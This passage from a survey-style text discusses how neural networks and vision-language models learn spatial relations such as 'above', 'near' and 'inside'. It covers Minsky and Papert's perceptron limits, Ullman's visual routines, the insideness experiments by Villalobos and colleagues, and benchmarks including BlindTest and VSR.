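One plausible explanation is that a network can recognise many spatial arrangements from their overall layout, but to judge sameness it must compare two shapes that may both be unfamiliar. If so, the spatial result is encouraging but limited, because recognising layouts may not be enough to tell whether something is inside a new kind of container. However, in 2023 Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues reported that some networks already trained on large image collections could learn to judge whether shapes were the same or different, and could do so almost perfectly on unfamiliar kinds of picture.

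### Training on everything

Results like that have encouraged the broader view that a network trained on enough images and text will learn spatial relations along with everything else, without special detectors or a separate module for comparing pairs. Modern VLMs already compare patches pair by pair in the layers that pass information between them, so the standard design now includes a version of the Relation Network's main idea.

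One objection is that ordinary captions rarely mention spatial relations that anyone can see in the picture, such as a cup being above a table. Supporters can reply that more data can fix this. In *SpatialVLM* (2024), Boyuan Chen and colleagues attributed vision-language models' weakness in spatial reasoning to missing training data, and generated about two billion spatial questions and answers from ten million photographs to supply it.

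The view makes different predictions for the different rungs of the ladder:

1. **New examples of the same kind.** Performance should be close to perfect, as it nearly was on CLEVR.
2. **New objects.** There should be almost no loss, because a network that has seen millions of shoes and boxes can combine them even if it has never seen a shoe inside a box.
3. **New shapes or layouts.** Winding containers and unusual positions should cause some errors at first, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases should shrink as training grows.
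4. **New viewpoints.** This skill should come later, since few captions describe a scene as someone across the room would see it. Video and three-dimensional data should speed it up.
5. **Longer chains of relations.** Larger models should handle longer chains before they start to fail. Unlike the rule for "inside", however, training provides no guarantee for chains of every length.

If the gaps on the third and fourth rungs stayed the same size as models and training data grew, that would be strong evidence against the view. Shrinking gaps would be harder to interpret. A network might do better on winding containers because it has learned what "inside" means, or because its training data now includes more winding containers. To tell which, researchers need to test it on shapes they are sure were absent from the training data, and such shapes become harder to find as the data grows to include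 most of the pictures on the internet.

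## Whether networks share people's graded judgements

The Attentional Vector Sum (AVS) model closely matches people's ratings when only the target's position changes. But people also rate the same position differently depending on what the objects are and what they are doing. To match people's judgements, a network has to reproduce these context effects as well as the gradual fall in ratings for "above" as a ball moves sideways.

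### Umbrellas, ping-pong balls and teapots

In 2001, the psychologist Kenny Coventry and colleagues asked people to rate sentences such as "the umbrella is over the man". The pictures varied the angle of the umbrella and whether it kept the rain off. Ratings were highest when the man stayed dry and lowest when the rain fell on him, even if the umbrella was in the ideal position. Cangelosi, Coventry and colleagues report in *Grounding Language in Perception* that whether the umbrella kept the rain off predicted ratings of "over" and "under" better than its position did, while position was the better predictor for "above" and "below".

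*Spatial Prepositions and Vague Quantifiers* lists similar findings for other words, including one by Carlson-Radvansky and Radvansky for "in front of" and "behind". For "in", researchers used pictures of ping-pong balls piled high in containers, many with a string attached to the top ball. Ratings of "in" rose with separate judgements of how likely the ball was to stay in place relative to the container if someone moved the container. The name of an object also affects which preposition people choose. *Investigating the Dimensions of Spatial Language* describes an experiment in which people said an object was "in" a dish but "on" a plate, although the two scenes differed only in the label.

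Coventry and Simon Garrod explain these results with their functional geometric framework, in which how well a preposition fits depends on where the objects are, what people expect to happen to them, and what people know about objects of that kind. The importance of each factor varies by word, with geometry counting for more in "above" and function for more in "over".

Coventry and colleagues tested the role of expectations with scenes of pouring. A container such as a teapot appeared in one of six positions above a plate, dish or bowl, and its liquid either landed in the lower container, missed it or was absent. People rated the four prepositions from 1 to 9, and it made no difference whether they watched the whole film or only the end. The outcome still affected ratings when people saw only an early frame, with the liquid just starting to emerge, so they had apparently predicted where it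 would land. In a further experiment, ratings correlated with people's estimates of how much liquid would reach the right place. A formula that receives only the positions of the teapot and the bowl must give the same score whether the liquid lands in the bowl, misses it or is absent.

### A network that predicts the pouring

Cangelosi and colleagues built a network to match these ratings. They used 216 films, one for every combination of three lower containers, lid on or off, six teapot positions, two teapot directions and three outcomes. The system works like this:

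1. A vision program takes seven frames from each film and turns each frame into three coarse maps of 9 by 12 cells, one each for the teapot, the liquid and the lower container.
2. Three small recurrent networks, which feed their earlier activity back in as a kind of memory, learn to predict the next frame. The network for the liquid compresses its movement into 20 numbers. The other two objects don't move, so five numbers are enough for each.
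3. Another network receives these 30 numbers and the names of the objects. It has one output each for "over", "under", "above" and "below", which represents how well that word fits.

Speakers usually choose one word for a scene rather than rating all four, so the researchers didn't train the network on the ratings directly. They converted each rating into a number of training examples that marked one word as right and the other three as wrong. In one case, words with ratings of 7.12, 7.08, 4.32 and 3.96 got 28, 28, 9 and 7 examples. The network therefore had to learn graded judgements from single choices, much as a child or a model trained on captions would.

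The typical error was 0.044 on the 195 films used for training and 0.05 on the other 21. In a harder test, the system received only the first three frames of each film, generated the rest and rated the predicted outcome. Its error was 0.051 compared with the ratings of people who had also judged from an early frame. Function and geometry affected the network's ratings of the four words in the same way as they affected people's.

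The researchers calculated these errors by comparing the outputs with the converted ratings, not as fractions of the nine-point scale, so we can't compare 0.05 with the AVS model's 0.0735. If the outputs are shares of the training examples, the four words above should get about 0.39, 0.39, 0.13 and 0.10. An error of 0.05 would usually leave the good words ahead of the poor ones, but it could easily reverse the order of the two poor ones. The test films recombined containers, positions and outcomes from the training films, so this success is on the first rung of the ladder.

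### Unfamiliar phrases and unfamiliar objects

Ghanimifard and Dobnik, in *Learning to Compose Spatial Relations with Grounded Neural Language Models*, tested whether a network could work out the spatial template for a phrase it had not met in training. They took Logan and Sadler's ratings for ten words, converted each rating into a score p = (rating − 1) / 8, and combined the scores as follows:

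A and B: p(A) · p(B)

either A or B: p(A) + p(B) − p(A) · p(B)

not A: 1 − p(A)

Suppose a position is rated 7 for "above" and 5 for "right of", which gives scores of 0.75 and 0.5. Then "above and right of" scores 0.375, "either above or right of" scores 0.875, and "not above" scores 0.25.

The researchers trained a small recurrent network on phrases paired with positions, where better-fitting pairs appeared more often. They held back some of the "and" and "or" phrases from training, then tested whether the network ranked the 48 positions correctly for them. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the correct ranking.

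| Share of combined phrases held back | "A and B" | "either A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 100% | 0.29 | −0.23 |

The last row is unsurprising, because a network that was never trained on "and" has no way to learn its effect. The first row may slightly overstate how well the network handles new phrases. The phrases include both orders of each pair, so "left of and above" may have been in the training data when "above and left of" was not. The network also learned single words from phrases that contained them. When the researchers held back four of the ten single words, the average correlation for single words was 0.87, compared with 0.92 when they held back none.

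But the correct answers for the combined phrases came from the three formulas, not from people. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn from examples a rule for combining degrees, though writing down the rule gives perfect results on this test without any examples.

The case for learning is stronger with unfamiliar objects. Collell, Van Gool and Moens (2017), in *Acquiring Common Sense Spatial Knowledge through Implicit Spatial Templates*, trained a network to predict where one object lies relative to another in a photograph. The network receives three words, such as "man, riding, elephant", and the man's position and size, but not the photograph. Each word is represented by a vector learned from a large body of text, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. If the training data include people wearing sandals but nobody wearing boots, the network can still place the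 boots correctly, because the vectors for "boots" and "sandals" are similar.

To test this, Collell and colleagues removed 25 common objects, such as "elephant" and "shoes", from the training data. The network's predictions for these objects had an R² of 0.633, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With random vectors in place of the learned ones, R² fell to 0.438. The network correctly predicted whether the second object was above or below the first 74% of the time, compared with 63% for random vectors. Its predictions were still rough, as the predicted and true boxes shared more than half of their combined area in only 7.5% of cases. Even with all the objects in the training data, this figure was only 13%.

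Neither AVS nor the formulas for "near" contain knowledge about boots, so this is an advantage of learning. But the network predicts where objects usually are, which is different from judging how well a word fits a particular scene. If the man in the photograph has his boots on his hands, the network will still predict that they are on his feet.

### Near and far in a picture

In *From Pixels to Prepositions*, Raj, Chakravarthy and Sahoo (2024) trained a network to label objects in computer-generated images as near or far. The network was highly accurate when all the objects stood on the same plane and the camera was high enough.

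If the camera is at height h, the base of an object on the ground at distance d is arctan(h / d) below the horizontal. From a height of 2 m, an object 2 m away is 45 degrees down and one 4 m away is 27 degrees down, so they are easy to tell apart. From a height of 10 cm, the angles are only about 3 degrees and 1.4 degrees. If objects can float, the angle becomes an unreliable cue to distance, and a small ball nearby can look the same as a large ball far away.

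The network extracted information from the picture itself, whereas the formulas need someone to supply it. But it didn't learn what people mean by "near", because the labels came from a fixed distance threshold. The labels treated an object just inside the threshold as fully near and one just outside as fully far, regardless of what else was in the scene.

Cues like these can also mislead more recent models. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) finds that VLMs confuse an object's height in the picture with its distance, and that some do the same with size. Molmo and NVILA became less accurate as the farther object grew larger than the nearer one, while Qwen stayed close to chance. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) tested five VLMs on separate depth cues. They did best on height in the picture and relative size, but got only 54% right on each, compared with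 50% for guessing.

Measuring distance perfectly would not be enough to reproduce all of people's judgements. Wang and Hafri (2026), in *When "in" overrides "near"*, showed people two blue circles and asked which was nearer to a blue edge. People were slower and less accurate when a circle was inside a square, even though they were told to ignore everything that wasn't blue. Containment seems to interfere with judgements of distance, and Kelleher and Costello's formula for "near" would not produce this effect.

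### Models without training on ratings

Fitting a network to people's ratings shows that it can represent degrees. But the broader claim that learning is enough is about models that learn from ordinary text and images, so a better test is whether these models share people's judgements without being trained on them. Few studies have tested this. In an early attempt, Wicke and Wachowiak repeated three psychological experiments with language models and found some correlation with people's answers (*Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models*).

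*Spatial Representation of Large Language Models in 2D Scene* (Wu and Deng, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It gave five language models the coordinates of two objects on a seven-by-seven grid and asked them to rate "above", "below", "left" and "right" from 1 to 7. GPT-4 generally rated correct descriptions higher than incorrect ones, except for "right". People's ratings peak when one object lies directly along the relevant axis from the other, but none of the models reproduced this pattern. GPT-4, for example, rated "below" higher towards the bottom left than directly underneath. It seems to recognise the clear cases without sharing people's judgements of degree. However, the models received only text, and even GPT-4 is several generations behind the best models of late 2026.

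"This" and "that" provide another test, because people's choice between them shifts gradually with distance. In *Evaluation of Multilingual Ability to Use Spatial Deictic Expressions in Vision-Language Models*, Watanabe, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) gave four open VLMs pictures of a disk on a table, 0.25, 1.5 or 2.75 metres away. They compared the models' probabilities for each word with the choices of Japanese, Korean, English and Chinese speakers in an earlier experiment by Coventry and colleagues. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and language that they could score, the model was further from people's choices than a baseline that gave every word the same probability. The exceptions were Qwen3-VL 8B in English and Qwen3-VL 32B in Chinese.

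In Japanese, people's most frequent choice changed from *kono* to *sono* to *ano* as the disk moved away, while each model's most frequent choice stayed the same at all three distances. The results come from a single prompt and cover only the pictures whose colour and shape the model named correctly, as few as 12 of 60. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) reports similar differences between people and language models in a test of how they interpret such words. The models often chose "all of the above", which only about 0.5% of people did.

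Li, Carstensen and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Quantifying and extending the coverage of spatial categorization data sets*. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to name the relations in 71 drawings, such as a cup on a table. Across seven languages, its answer matched at least one speaker's for 91% of the drawings, and on average 48% of speakers had given the same answer. Speakers disagree with each other, so even the best possible answers would score below 100% on this second measure. In English, Chinese, French and Japanese, the model was within 15 percentage points of the highest possible score. In Spanish it was less precise, using the general word *en* for 41 drawings where speakers often preferred something more specific.

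However, the results barely changed when Li and colleagues removed the drawings and left only the names of the objects (90% and 49%). The prompt also included a spatial word for each scene in another language, usually English, so the model could have got many answers by translating that word. The results are evidence that the model has learned how languages divide up "in" and "on", but not that it can grade a relation in a picture.

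Whether a language model calls two places "near" can depend on the format of the question. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the distance at which models switch from calling two places close to calling them far apart. For places in the UK, most models switched well below the median distance in a two-way choice, but at about 92% to 94% of it in a multiple-choice format that named three candidates. This shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because people's use of "near" also depends on the alternatives. But the benchmark compares models with the median distance rather than with people's judgements, so it can't show whether people would shift in the same way.

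Some networks struggle even with clear cases. In *A benchmark dataset for perceiving object spatial relationships*, Woo, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) asked 40 people which of two pictures showed the same relation as a third, such as support or containment, when the objects and viewpoints differed. People got 97% right, the best pre-trained vision network got 67.5%, and guessing would get 50%. The study tested networks that process images or video, not the large VLMs that answer questions in words.

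### Comparing networks with formulas

When someone can supply the measurements, the evidence slightly favours formulas. They did at least as well overall as small networks in comparisons by Platonov and colleagues and by Richard-Bollans and colleagues, although those networks had little data.

Hand-built models and learned networks are more evenly matched on context effects. Carlson and colleagues' version of AVS and Richard-Bollans and colleagues' physics simulation both include function, but a person has to decide in advance which aspects of it matter. Cangelosi and colleagues' network learned from examples to predict the pouring, although a separate program had to pick out the objects. Learning has a clear advantage for knowledge about unfamiliar objects.

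Ordinary text and images may still be suitable training data, despite the poor results from general-purpose models. Cangelosi and colleagues' network learned degrees of fit from single word choices, which captions also provide. But people may use "above" in captions mainly when it fits well, which would leave a model with few examples of cases where it fits only moderately well.

A useful experiment would be to give a current VLM pictures of Regier and Carlson's 337 arrangements, ask it to rate "above", and compare its error with the 7% that AVS achieved. If the VLM did better without training on such ratings, that would be strong evidence for learning. The pictures would have to be new, because the ratings and the formula have been public for 25 years and could be in the VLM's training data.

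## Whether networks learn "inside" as a rule or as a set of familiar shapes

Whether a pear is "in" a bowl depends partly on what would happen to the pear if someone moved the bowl. For a dot and a closed curve on a blank page, only geometry matters, and the dot is either inside the curve or outside it. If a network gets the answer right for some curves and wrong for others, neither vagueness nor context can explain the difference.

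Memorising curves is not a practical way to pass this test, because there are too many of them. Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, put the number of closed curves that fit in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels at more than 10⁴⁷. Looking only at the area around the dot doesn't help much either. If the dot is between two parallel lines, its surroundings look the same whether the corridor is sealed or opens to the outside at the far end.

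A network that has learned a rule for "inside" should get unfamiliar curves right, while one that has learned a set of familiar shapes should succeed only on curves like those in its training. The second network would therefore fail at the third rung of the ladder, new shapes. Kim, Ricci and Serre's networks succeeded with one kind of drawing, which is compatible with either explanation.

### What local evidence misses

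The best-known early result on this kind of problem concerns a simple machine called a perceptron. A perceptron runs many small tests φ on a picture X, each with a result of 0 or 1. It multiplies each result by a weight α, adds them up, and answers yes if the total is above a threshold θ:

ψ(X) = 1 if Σ α_φ φ(X) > θ, and 0 otherwise

Training a perceptron changes the weights on its tests but not the tests themselves. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that if each test covers only a patch of the picture up to some fixed width, the machine cannot determine whether all the parts of a figure are connected. This problem is closely related to "inside", because a dot is outside a curve exactly when some path connects it to the edge of the picture without crossing the curve.

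The proof needs only four figures. One version uses three long parallel bars, with a link near each end. Each link joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If both links go up, the bottom bar is disconnected, and if both go down, the top bar is. If one goes up and the other down, the whole figure is connected.

Suppose the threshold is 0 and the total is −1 when both links go up. Flipping either link alone connects the figure, so it must raise the total above 0, say from −1 to 1. The bars are so long that no test covers both ends, so flipping both links adds the two changes and raises the total by 4, to 3. The perceptron then classifies the figure as connected, although the top bar is now detached. Other weights don't help, because if each change is large enough to cross the threshold alone, the two together will always cross it.

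Minsky and Papert extended the result to tests that can use points anywhere in the picture, as long as the number of points per test is limited. Some properties of a whole figure need only a few points per test. Three are enough for convexity, because a figure is not convex if a point outside it lies on the straight line between two of its points. For connectedness, the number needed grows with the size of the picture. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares whose opposite edges join up, the perceptron needs tests that each use many hundreds of points.

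These theorems apply to machines that have a single layer of adjustable weights on top of restricted tests and "no loops or feedback paths". They don't cover networks that learn several layers of features, or recurrent networks, which have loops. Minsky and Papert (1967) discussed a two-layer machine in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*. They conjectured that it would need almost as many units as there are closed curves in the grid to detect connectedness, but they had no proof and said they did not understand such machines very well.

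The same paper gives a step-by-step procedure that solves the problem while storing only two positions at a time. It scans the picture, and whenever it enters the figure from the background, it follows the boundary it has just met. If it reaches a point that the scan has already passed, this part belongs to a piece it has already found. If it gets back to its starting point first, the piece is new. Minsky and Papert thought that perceptrons failed because connectedness has "an inherently serial character", meaning that detecting it takes a sequence of steps, each depending on the last.

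### Counting crossings and colouring in

The vision researcher Shimon Ullman reached a similar view about human sight. In *Visual Cognition and Visual Routines* (1996), he doubts that anyone could build an "inside" detector by combining detectors for edges and corners into detectors for larger shapes. He proposes instead that the visual system applies visual routines, which are sequences of basic operations that work on any picture. He describes two possible routines for "inside", and both can be tried on a small grid. The # signs form a closed curve shaped like a thick U, and the letters mark four blank cells.

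```
. . . . . . . . .
. # # # . # # # .
. # A # B # C # .
. # D # # # . # .
. # . . . . . # .
. # # # # # # # .
. . . . . . . . .
```

The ray-crossing routine draws a straight line from a cell to the edge of the picture and counts how often the line crosses the curve. Each crossing takes the line from inside to outside or back, so an odd number means the cell is inside. A line drawn to the right crosses the curve three times from A, twice from B and once from C. So A and C are inside, and B, which lies in the notch of the U, is outside.

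D is harder because its line runs along the floor of the notch before it reaches the right-hand side of the curve. The line touches the floor without passing through it, so the routine has to treat this contact differently from a crossing. Ullman counts it as two, which keeps the total odd and correctly puts D inside. A program that counted the # signs on the line would get four and put D outside.

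The colouring routine starts at the border of the picture, which is outside, and spreads colour to neighbouring cells until it meets the curve. In this grid, the first round colours the mouth of the notch and the second colours B. The third changes nothing, so the routine stops. The nine blank cells still uncoloured, including A, C and D, are inside. In 1992 Luo, Koch and Mathur built a chip that does much the same with electricity. Voltage spreads across a grid of resistors, and switches open at edges in the picture to stop it.

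Neither routine matches human vision very well. Ray crossing works only if the curve is closed and stands alone, since a stray line elsewhere can change the count. People cope easily with such pictures. Colouring handles more of these pictures, but it takes longer for larger figures, whereas people take about the same time. Ullman suggests that colouring at several levels of detail at once could reduce this problem. People do slow down when the curve becomes very convoluted.

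Pigeons, which are good at recognising and sorting pictures, do much worse. Ullman cites experiments in which they judged inside and outside correctly only for simple figures. They seemed to rely on local cues, such as whether the nearby curve bulged in or out. A pigeon tested only on simple figures might therefore appear to have learned the relation.

### Two networks that solve every curve

Villalobos and colleagues first asked whether networks of a practical size could carry out these routines. They studied segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image. These networks are mostly convolutional, meaning they apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every position.

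Their first network counts crossings. It works like this:

1. One layer marks every curve pixel that has another curve pixel directly below it. If X is 1 on the curve and 0 elsewhere, the result for row i and column j is max(0, Xᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − 1). This solves the problem with D. The floor of the notch has blank cells below it, so only the right-hand side of the curve counts, and the total is one.
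2. The next layers add up the marks to the right of each pixel. They use dilated convolutions, whose kernels combine pixels that are some distance apart. The first layer adds the mark from the next pixel, the second adds the total from two pixels away, the third from four, and so on. For A, the total rises from one to two to three as the stretch covered grows from two cells to four to eight.
3. The last two layers work out whether the total n is odd or even. For each even number m, they compute 2·max(0, n − m + ½) − 4·max(0, n − m) + 2·max(0, n − m − ½), which is 1 if n equals m and 0 for any other whole number. Adding up the results gives 1 for an even total and 0 for an odd one.

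Because the stretch doubles with each layer, an image N pixels wide needs only about log₂(N) dilated layers, or six for 42 pixels. The layers that tell odd from even need about 3N/2 kernels, or 63 for the same width.

The second network colours. It is recurrent, so it applies the same weights over and over, and a single step needs to look only at a pixel and its neighbours. In the simplest version, each pixel has one number h, which is 1 if the network has marked the pixel as outside and 0 if it hasn't. The update is

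h(t + 1) = sig(q · (S − 5X − ½))

where S is the number of pixels marked as outside among the pixel itself and its four neighbours. The number q is large, so the result is almost exactly 0 or 1. For a blank pixel with one outside neighbour, S is 1 and the bracket is positive, so the colour spreads. With no outside neighbours, the bracket is −½ and the pixel keeps its 0. For a pixel on the curve, the bracket is negative whatever its neighbours are, so the colour stops there.

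Villalobos and colleagues prove that a convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM), a common kind of recurrent network with a memory at each pixel, can do the same with a single 3 × 3 kernel. One part of the network spreads the "outside" mark in every direction. Another part holds a negative of the picture, with 0 on the curve and 1 everywhere else. Multiplying the two removes any mark on the curve. The kernel is the same size for any picture, although larger pictures can take more steps.

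With weights set by hand in this way, the networks got every pixel right. They can therefore express the rule, so the limit that Minsky and Papert proved for perceptrons does not apply to them, and any failure after training must have another cause.

### Training on one family of curves

The researchers then trained networks from examples, using pictures of 42 by 42 pixels. They wrote programs to generate three families of curves:

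- **Polar** curves connect points scattered around a centre with straight lines, which gives blobs and jagged stars. There were five versions, with up to 4, 9, 14, 19 or 24 corners.
- **Spiral** curves are long, winding corridors that the program extends until there is no room left.
- **Digs** curves start as a rectangle, and the program then cuts between one and ten slots into it.

Each set had 95,000 curves for training, 5,000 for choosing between versions of a network, and 10,000 for testing. Each test picture had to differ from every training picture in at least a quarter of the curve's pixels. A network got credit for a picture only if it correctly labelled every pixel not on the curve. Villalobos and colleagues trained several thousand networks on each set and reported the best of each type.

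The dilated network, a two-layer ConvLSTM and UNet (a popular network for medical images) all scored close to 100% on new Polar curves when they had trained on Polar curves with the same number of corners. From these scores alone, one could reasonably conclude that the networks had learned "inside".

Networks scored lower when the test curves differed from the ones they were trained on. Networks trained on Polar curves with few corners had trouble with Polar curves that had more. Those trained on curves with up to 24 corners could handle the simpler ones, but not Spiral or Digs curves. Networks trained on Spiral curves did well only on that family.

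Training on Polar and Spiral together didn't solve the problem, and sometimes made it worse. UNet did better on Digs after training on Polar alone than after training on both. The dilated network lost more than six percentage points on Polar and Spiral. This is some evidence against the view that more varied examples will eventually produce a general skill, although two families are not much variety.

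Pretraining on photographs didn't help either. DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network at the time, was trained on ordinary images and then adapted to Polar and Spiral curves. It labelled every pixel correctly in 37% of pictures from those two families and in 2% of pictures from Digs. This scoring is strict, since one wrong pixel among well over a thousand makes the whole picture wrong, and on Polar and Spiral DeepLabv3+ labelled most pixels correctly except near the curve. But the hand-set networks got every pixel right in every picture.

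### What the networks had learned instead

To find out why the dilated network failed, the researchers looked for the pictures that most strongly activated its individual units. A unit in an early layer responded most strongly to parallel lines close together, and one in a later layer to the space in the middle of a spiral. Such features help the network recognise the curves in the training set, but detecting them is not the same as counting crossings. The spiral unit doesn't help with Digs curves, because they have no spiral centre.

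The two-layer ConvLSTM had learned half of the colouring routine. It correctly spread the "outside" mark inwards from the border, but it also spread the mark from the curve, both outwards and into the interior, when the curve should have blocked it. On familiar families of curves, it must have compensated in some way that didn't work for other curves.

Animals can make the same sort of mistake. Ullman describes octopuses that learned to tell squares from diamonds, whatever their size or position. They then treated triangles as diamonds, apparently because they had learned to look for a pointed top. Looking for a pointed top was enough to succeed in training, just as a network could get the Polar training pictures right by knowing Polar shapes well, without learning a rule for "inside".

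For mugs and drawers, it might not matter much if a network has learned familiar shapes instead of a rule. Most real containers come in a limited range of shapes, and a network that has learned enough of them will usually be right. But it gives no warning when a container is unlike those it has learned, and near-perfect scores on familiar shapes don't show how narrow its range is.

The results also show that a network may fail to learn a rule that it can provably represent. Training sometimes failed to fit even its own examples, and sometimes fit them perfectly with weights that didn't work on other examples. The table compares four networks that can all express one of Ullman's routines. The "ray network" is like the dilated one, except that it adds up each row with one long kernel.

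| Network | Routine it can express | After training: same family | After training: other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray network | crossing | poor, even on training pictures | not tested |
| One-layer ConvLSTM | colouring | poor, even on training pictures | not tested |
| Dilated network | crossing | almost perfect | fails |
| Two-layer ConvLSTM | colouring | almost perfect | fails |

The proof uses a one-layer ConvLSTM, so the right weights exist for that network, but training never came close to them. Adding a second layer, which the colouring routine doesn't need, made the training pictures much easier to fit. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that the extra weights may give training more paths to a solution.

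### Learning the rule from smaller pictures

The researchers also got recurrent networks to learn the rule by training them on small pictures. A recurrent network receives a correction only after its last step, and training has to trace the error back through all the earlier steps, which is difficult when there are many. A small picture needs fewer steps because the colour doesn't have as far to spread. Since every step does the same thing, a network that has learned the step on small pictures can repeat it more often on large ones.

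To test this idea, Villalobos and colleagues generated a fourth family of curves from random walks, in seven sizes from 8 by 8 to 42 by 42 pixels. They trained two kinds of recurrent network on each size, then tested them on the original Polar, Spiral and Digs pictures at full size. The best training size was 18 by 18 for the two-layer ConvLSTM and 14 by 14 for a simpler recurrent network with five kernels. Trained at those sizes, both networks labelled at least 80% of the pictures in every family completely correctly, but when trained on 42 by 42 pictures, they did so for fewer than 40% of the Spiral and Digs pictures.

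The large training pictures also contained random walks, so the difference between the two results can't be explained by random walks being better training material. The number of steps used in training also mattered, since both networks did well with few steps and failed with many.

In the successful ConvLSTM, "outside" now spread from the border and stopped at the curve. The network learned this routine without being given it, and its internal activity differed from that of the hand-set version, so it carried out the routine in a different way. This is good evidence that a network can learn "inside" as a rule, at least approximately. A perfect colouring routine would score 100% instead of 80%. Running the networks for more than 60 steps on the test pictures didn't improve the scores, so the remaining errors don't come from stopping too early.

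The success still depended on human design choices, as it did for Santoro and colleagues' Relation Network. A recurrent network with small kernels is well suited to colouring, and Villalobos and colleagues started the ConvLSTM off by marking the border as outside. They found no similar fix for networks without loops, and left open whether any training method would lead such networks to count crossings.

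They also tried teaching the simpler recurrent network the routine one step at a time, giving it the correct colouring for each step instead of only the final answer. Only 64 different situations can arise at a pixel, and the network learned to handle all of them in about 40% of attempts, depending on its random starting weights. When it did, it got more than 99% of the pictures right in every family, after fewer than 1,000 examples. But the researchers had to know the routine already to train the network this way, and anyone who knows it could write it as a program instead.

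The brain may use a faster version of colouring. Villalobos and colleagues cite evidence from Jeurissen and colleagues that, in human vision, the colour spreads quickly through wide open areas and slows down in narrow passages. If that is right, people judging an unfamiliar curve aren't recognising familiar shapes either. It also suggests how to speed up the learned routine, whose main drawback is that it moves only one pixel per step and can take very long to get through a winding corridor.

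### Vision-language models and closed curves

The networks in these experiments were small and specialised, and the results date from 2021. A current VLM has been trained on far more shapes and on many descriptions of the colouring routine, which programmers call flood fill, and can easily write a program for it. But a model that can state a rule can't necessarily apply it to a picture, and for some time VLMs were surprisingly bad at seeing how simple shapes were arranged. In 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues introduced BlindTest, a set of questions such as whether two circles overlap and how many times two lines cross. The four leading models they tested averaged less than 60% accuracy.

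The problem still existed in late 2025. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tested VLMs on topological properties, which depend on the structure of the whole image and can't be read from local details. No model did better than chance, even at the coarsest level of detail. Within each family of models, the more powerful ones with stronger reasoning were less accurate. Extra reasoning may not help because, even if judging connectedness and containment takes a sequence of steps, those steps have to operate on the picture, and it is hard to reason in words about a boundary that the model hasn't detected properly. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the visual part of the models, and doubt that making the models larger will fix it.

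Overall results looked very different less than a year later. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading systems on 55 sets of visual tasks in September 2026. On spatial reasoning about flat images, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0, slightly above the 95.8 for people. The other five systems scored between 79.3 (Fable 5) and 89.1 (Qwen 3.8-Max). Astra's score rose when it used more reasoning, whereas Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite trend on different tasks.

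It is therefore no longer safe to say that the best systems can't see simple spatial arrangements, but it is still unclear whether they have learned "inside" as a rule. Rasheed and colleagues included BlindTest in their comparison, but they report scores for broad abilities and not for each set of tasks, so the results don't show how well Astra judges overlap or follows a line. Even a perfect score on BlindTest wouldn't show that a system had learned the rule, because the test has been public since 2024 and its circles and lines are very familiar shapes, on which UNet was also almost perfect.

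Villalobos and colleagues' method would work just as well for a VLM. A tester would need to invent a new family of curves, mark a dot in each picture and ask whether the dot is inside the curve. Longer and more winding curves would then show whether accuracy drops suddenly or the VLM just needs more time, as the colouring routine does. The VLM should have to answer without running code. If it copied the curve into a grid and ran flood fill on it, it would be applying a rule, which would be good enough for many purposes, but the rule would be in the program and the VLM would still have to copy the curve correctly.

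That last step may be the hardest. Rasheed and colleagues found some of the largest gaps in tasks that require exact measurements or faithful copying, and Astra's outlines of objects in video were still unreliable at precise boundaries and small structures. Such details can decide what counts as "inside", because if a single pixel of the curve is missing, the colour leaks through the gap and every cell inside becomes outside.

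## Whether vision-language models read the relation from the picture or guess it from the words

Telling whether a dot is inside a newly generated curve requires looking at the curve. But most people could answer "Is the mug on the table or under it?" without seeing the picture and usually be right. A vision-language model (VLM) could too, because it was trained on so much text. The answer it would give from the words alone is its prior.

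A model can do surprisingly well on spatial questions about pictures by guessing from the words alone. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) reports that GPT-1, a 2018 language model that can't process images, scored 27 percentage points above chance on the spatial questions in an earlier image benchmark.

A simple formula shows why this makes scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model reads the relation from the picture in a fraction s of cases and otherwise falls back on its prior, which is right with probability p:

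score = s + (1 − s) · p

If 90% of the mugs in a test are on tables, a model that ignores the picture and always guesses "on" scores 90%. A model that reads the relation correctly from the picture half the time and guesses "on" otherwise scores 95%, so the two are hard to tell apart. If guessing is right only 50% of the time, the same two models score 50% and 75%. Researchers therefore either design tests in which guessing from the words is no better than chance, or remove the picture and measure how often the model is still right.

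### Two pictures for one caption

Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022), in *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, took the first approach. Each item in their dataset (VSR) is a photograph with a caption, such as "the cat is behind the laptop", and the model has to say whether the caption is true. To write a caption, an annotator looked at two photographs that both showed a cat and a laptop, and picked a relation that held in one but not in the other. The caption then went into the dataset twice, once with each photograph, so knowing where cats usually sit is little help. (The balance isn't perfect, because the researchers later removed items that other annotators disputed.)

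VSR has 10,972 items covering 66 relations. People got 95.4% right. The best model, LXMERT, got 70.1% after training on part of the dataset, and CLIP got 56.0% without such training. VisualBERT got only 55.2% even with training, probably because it received no explicit information about where things were in the picture.

When the test used only objects absent from the training items, the best score dropped to 63.0%. The drop was steepest for words such as "near" and "far from", where accuracy fell from close to 75% to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned what counts as near for the new objects. Annotators also disagreed often about "near" but rarely about "inside".

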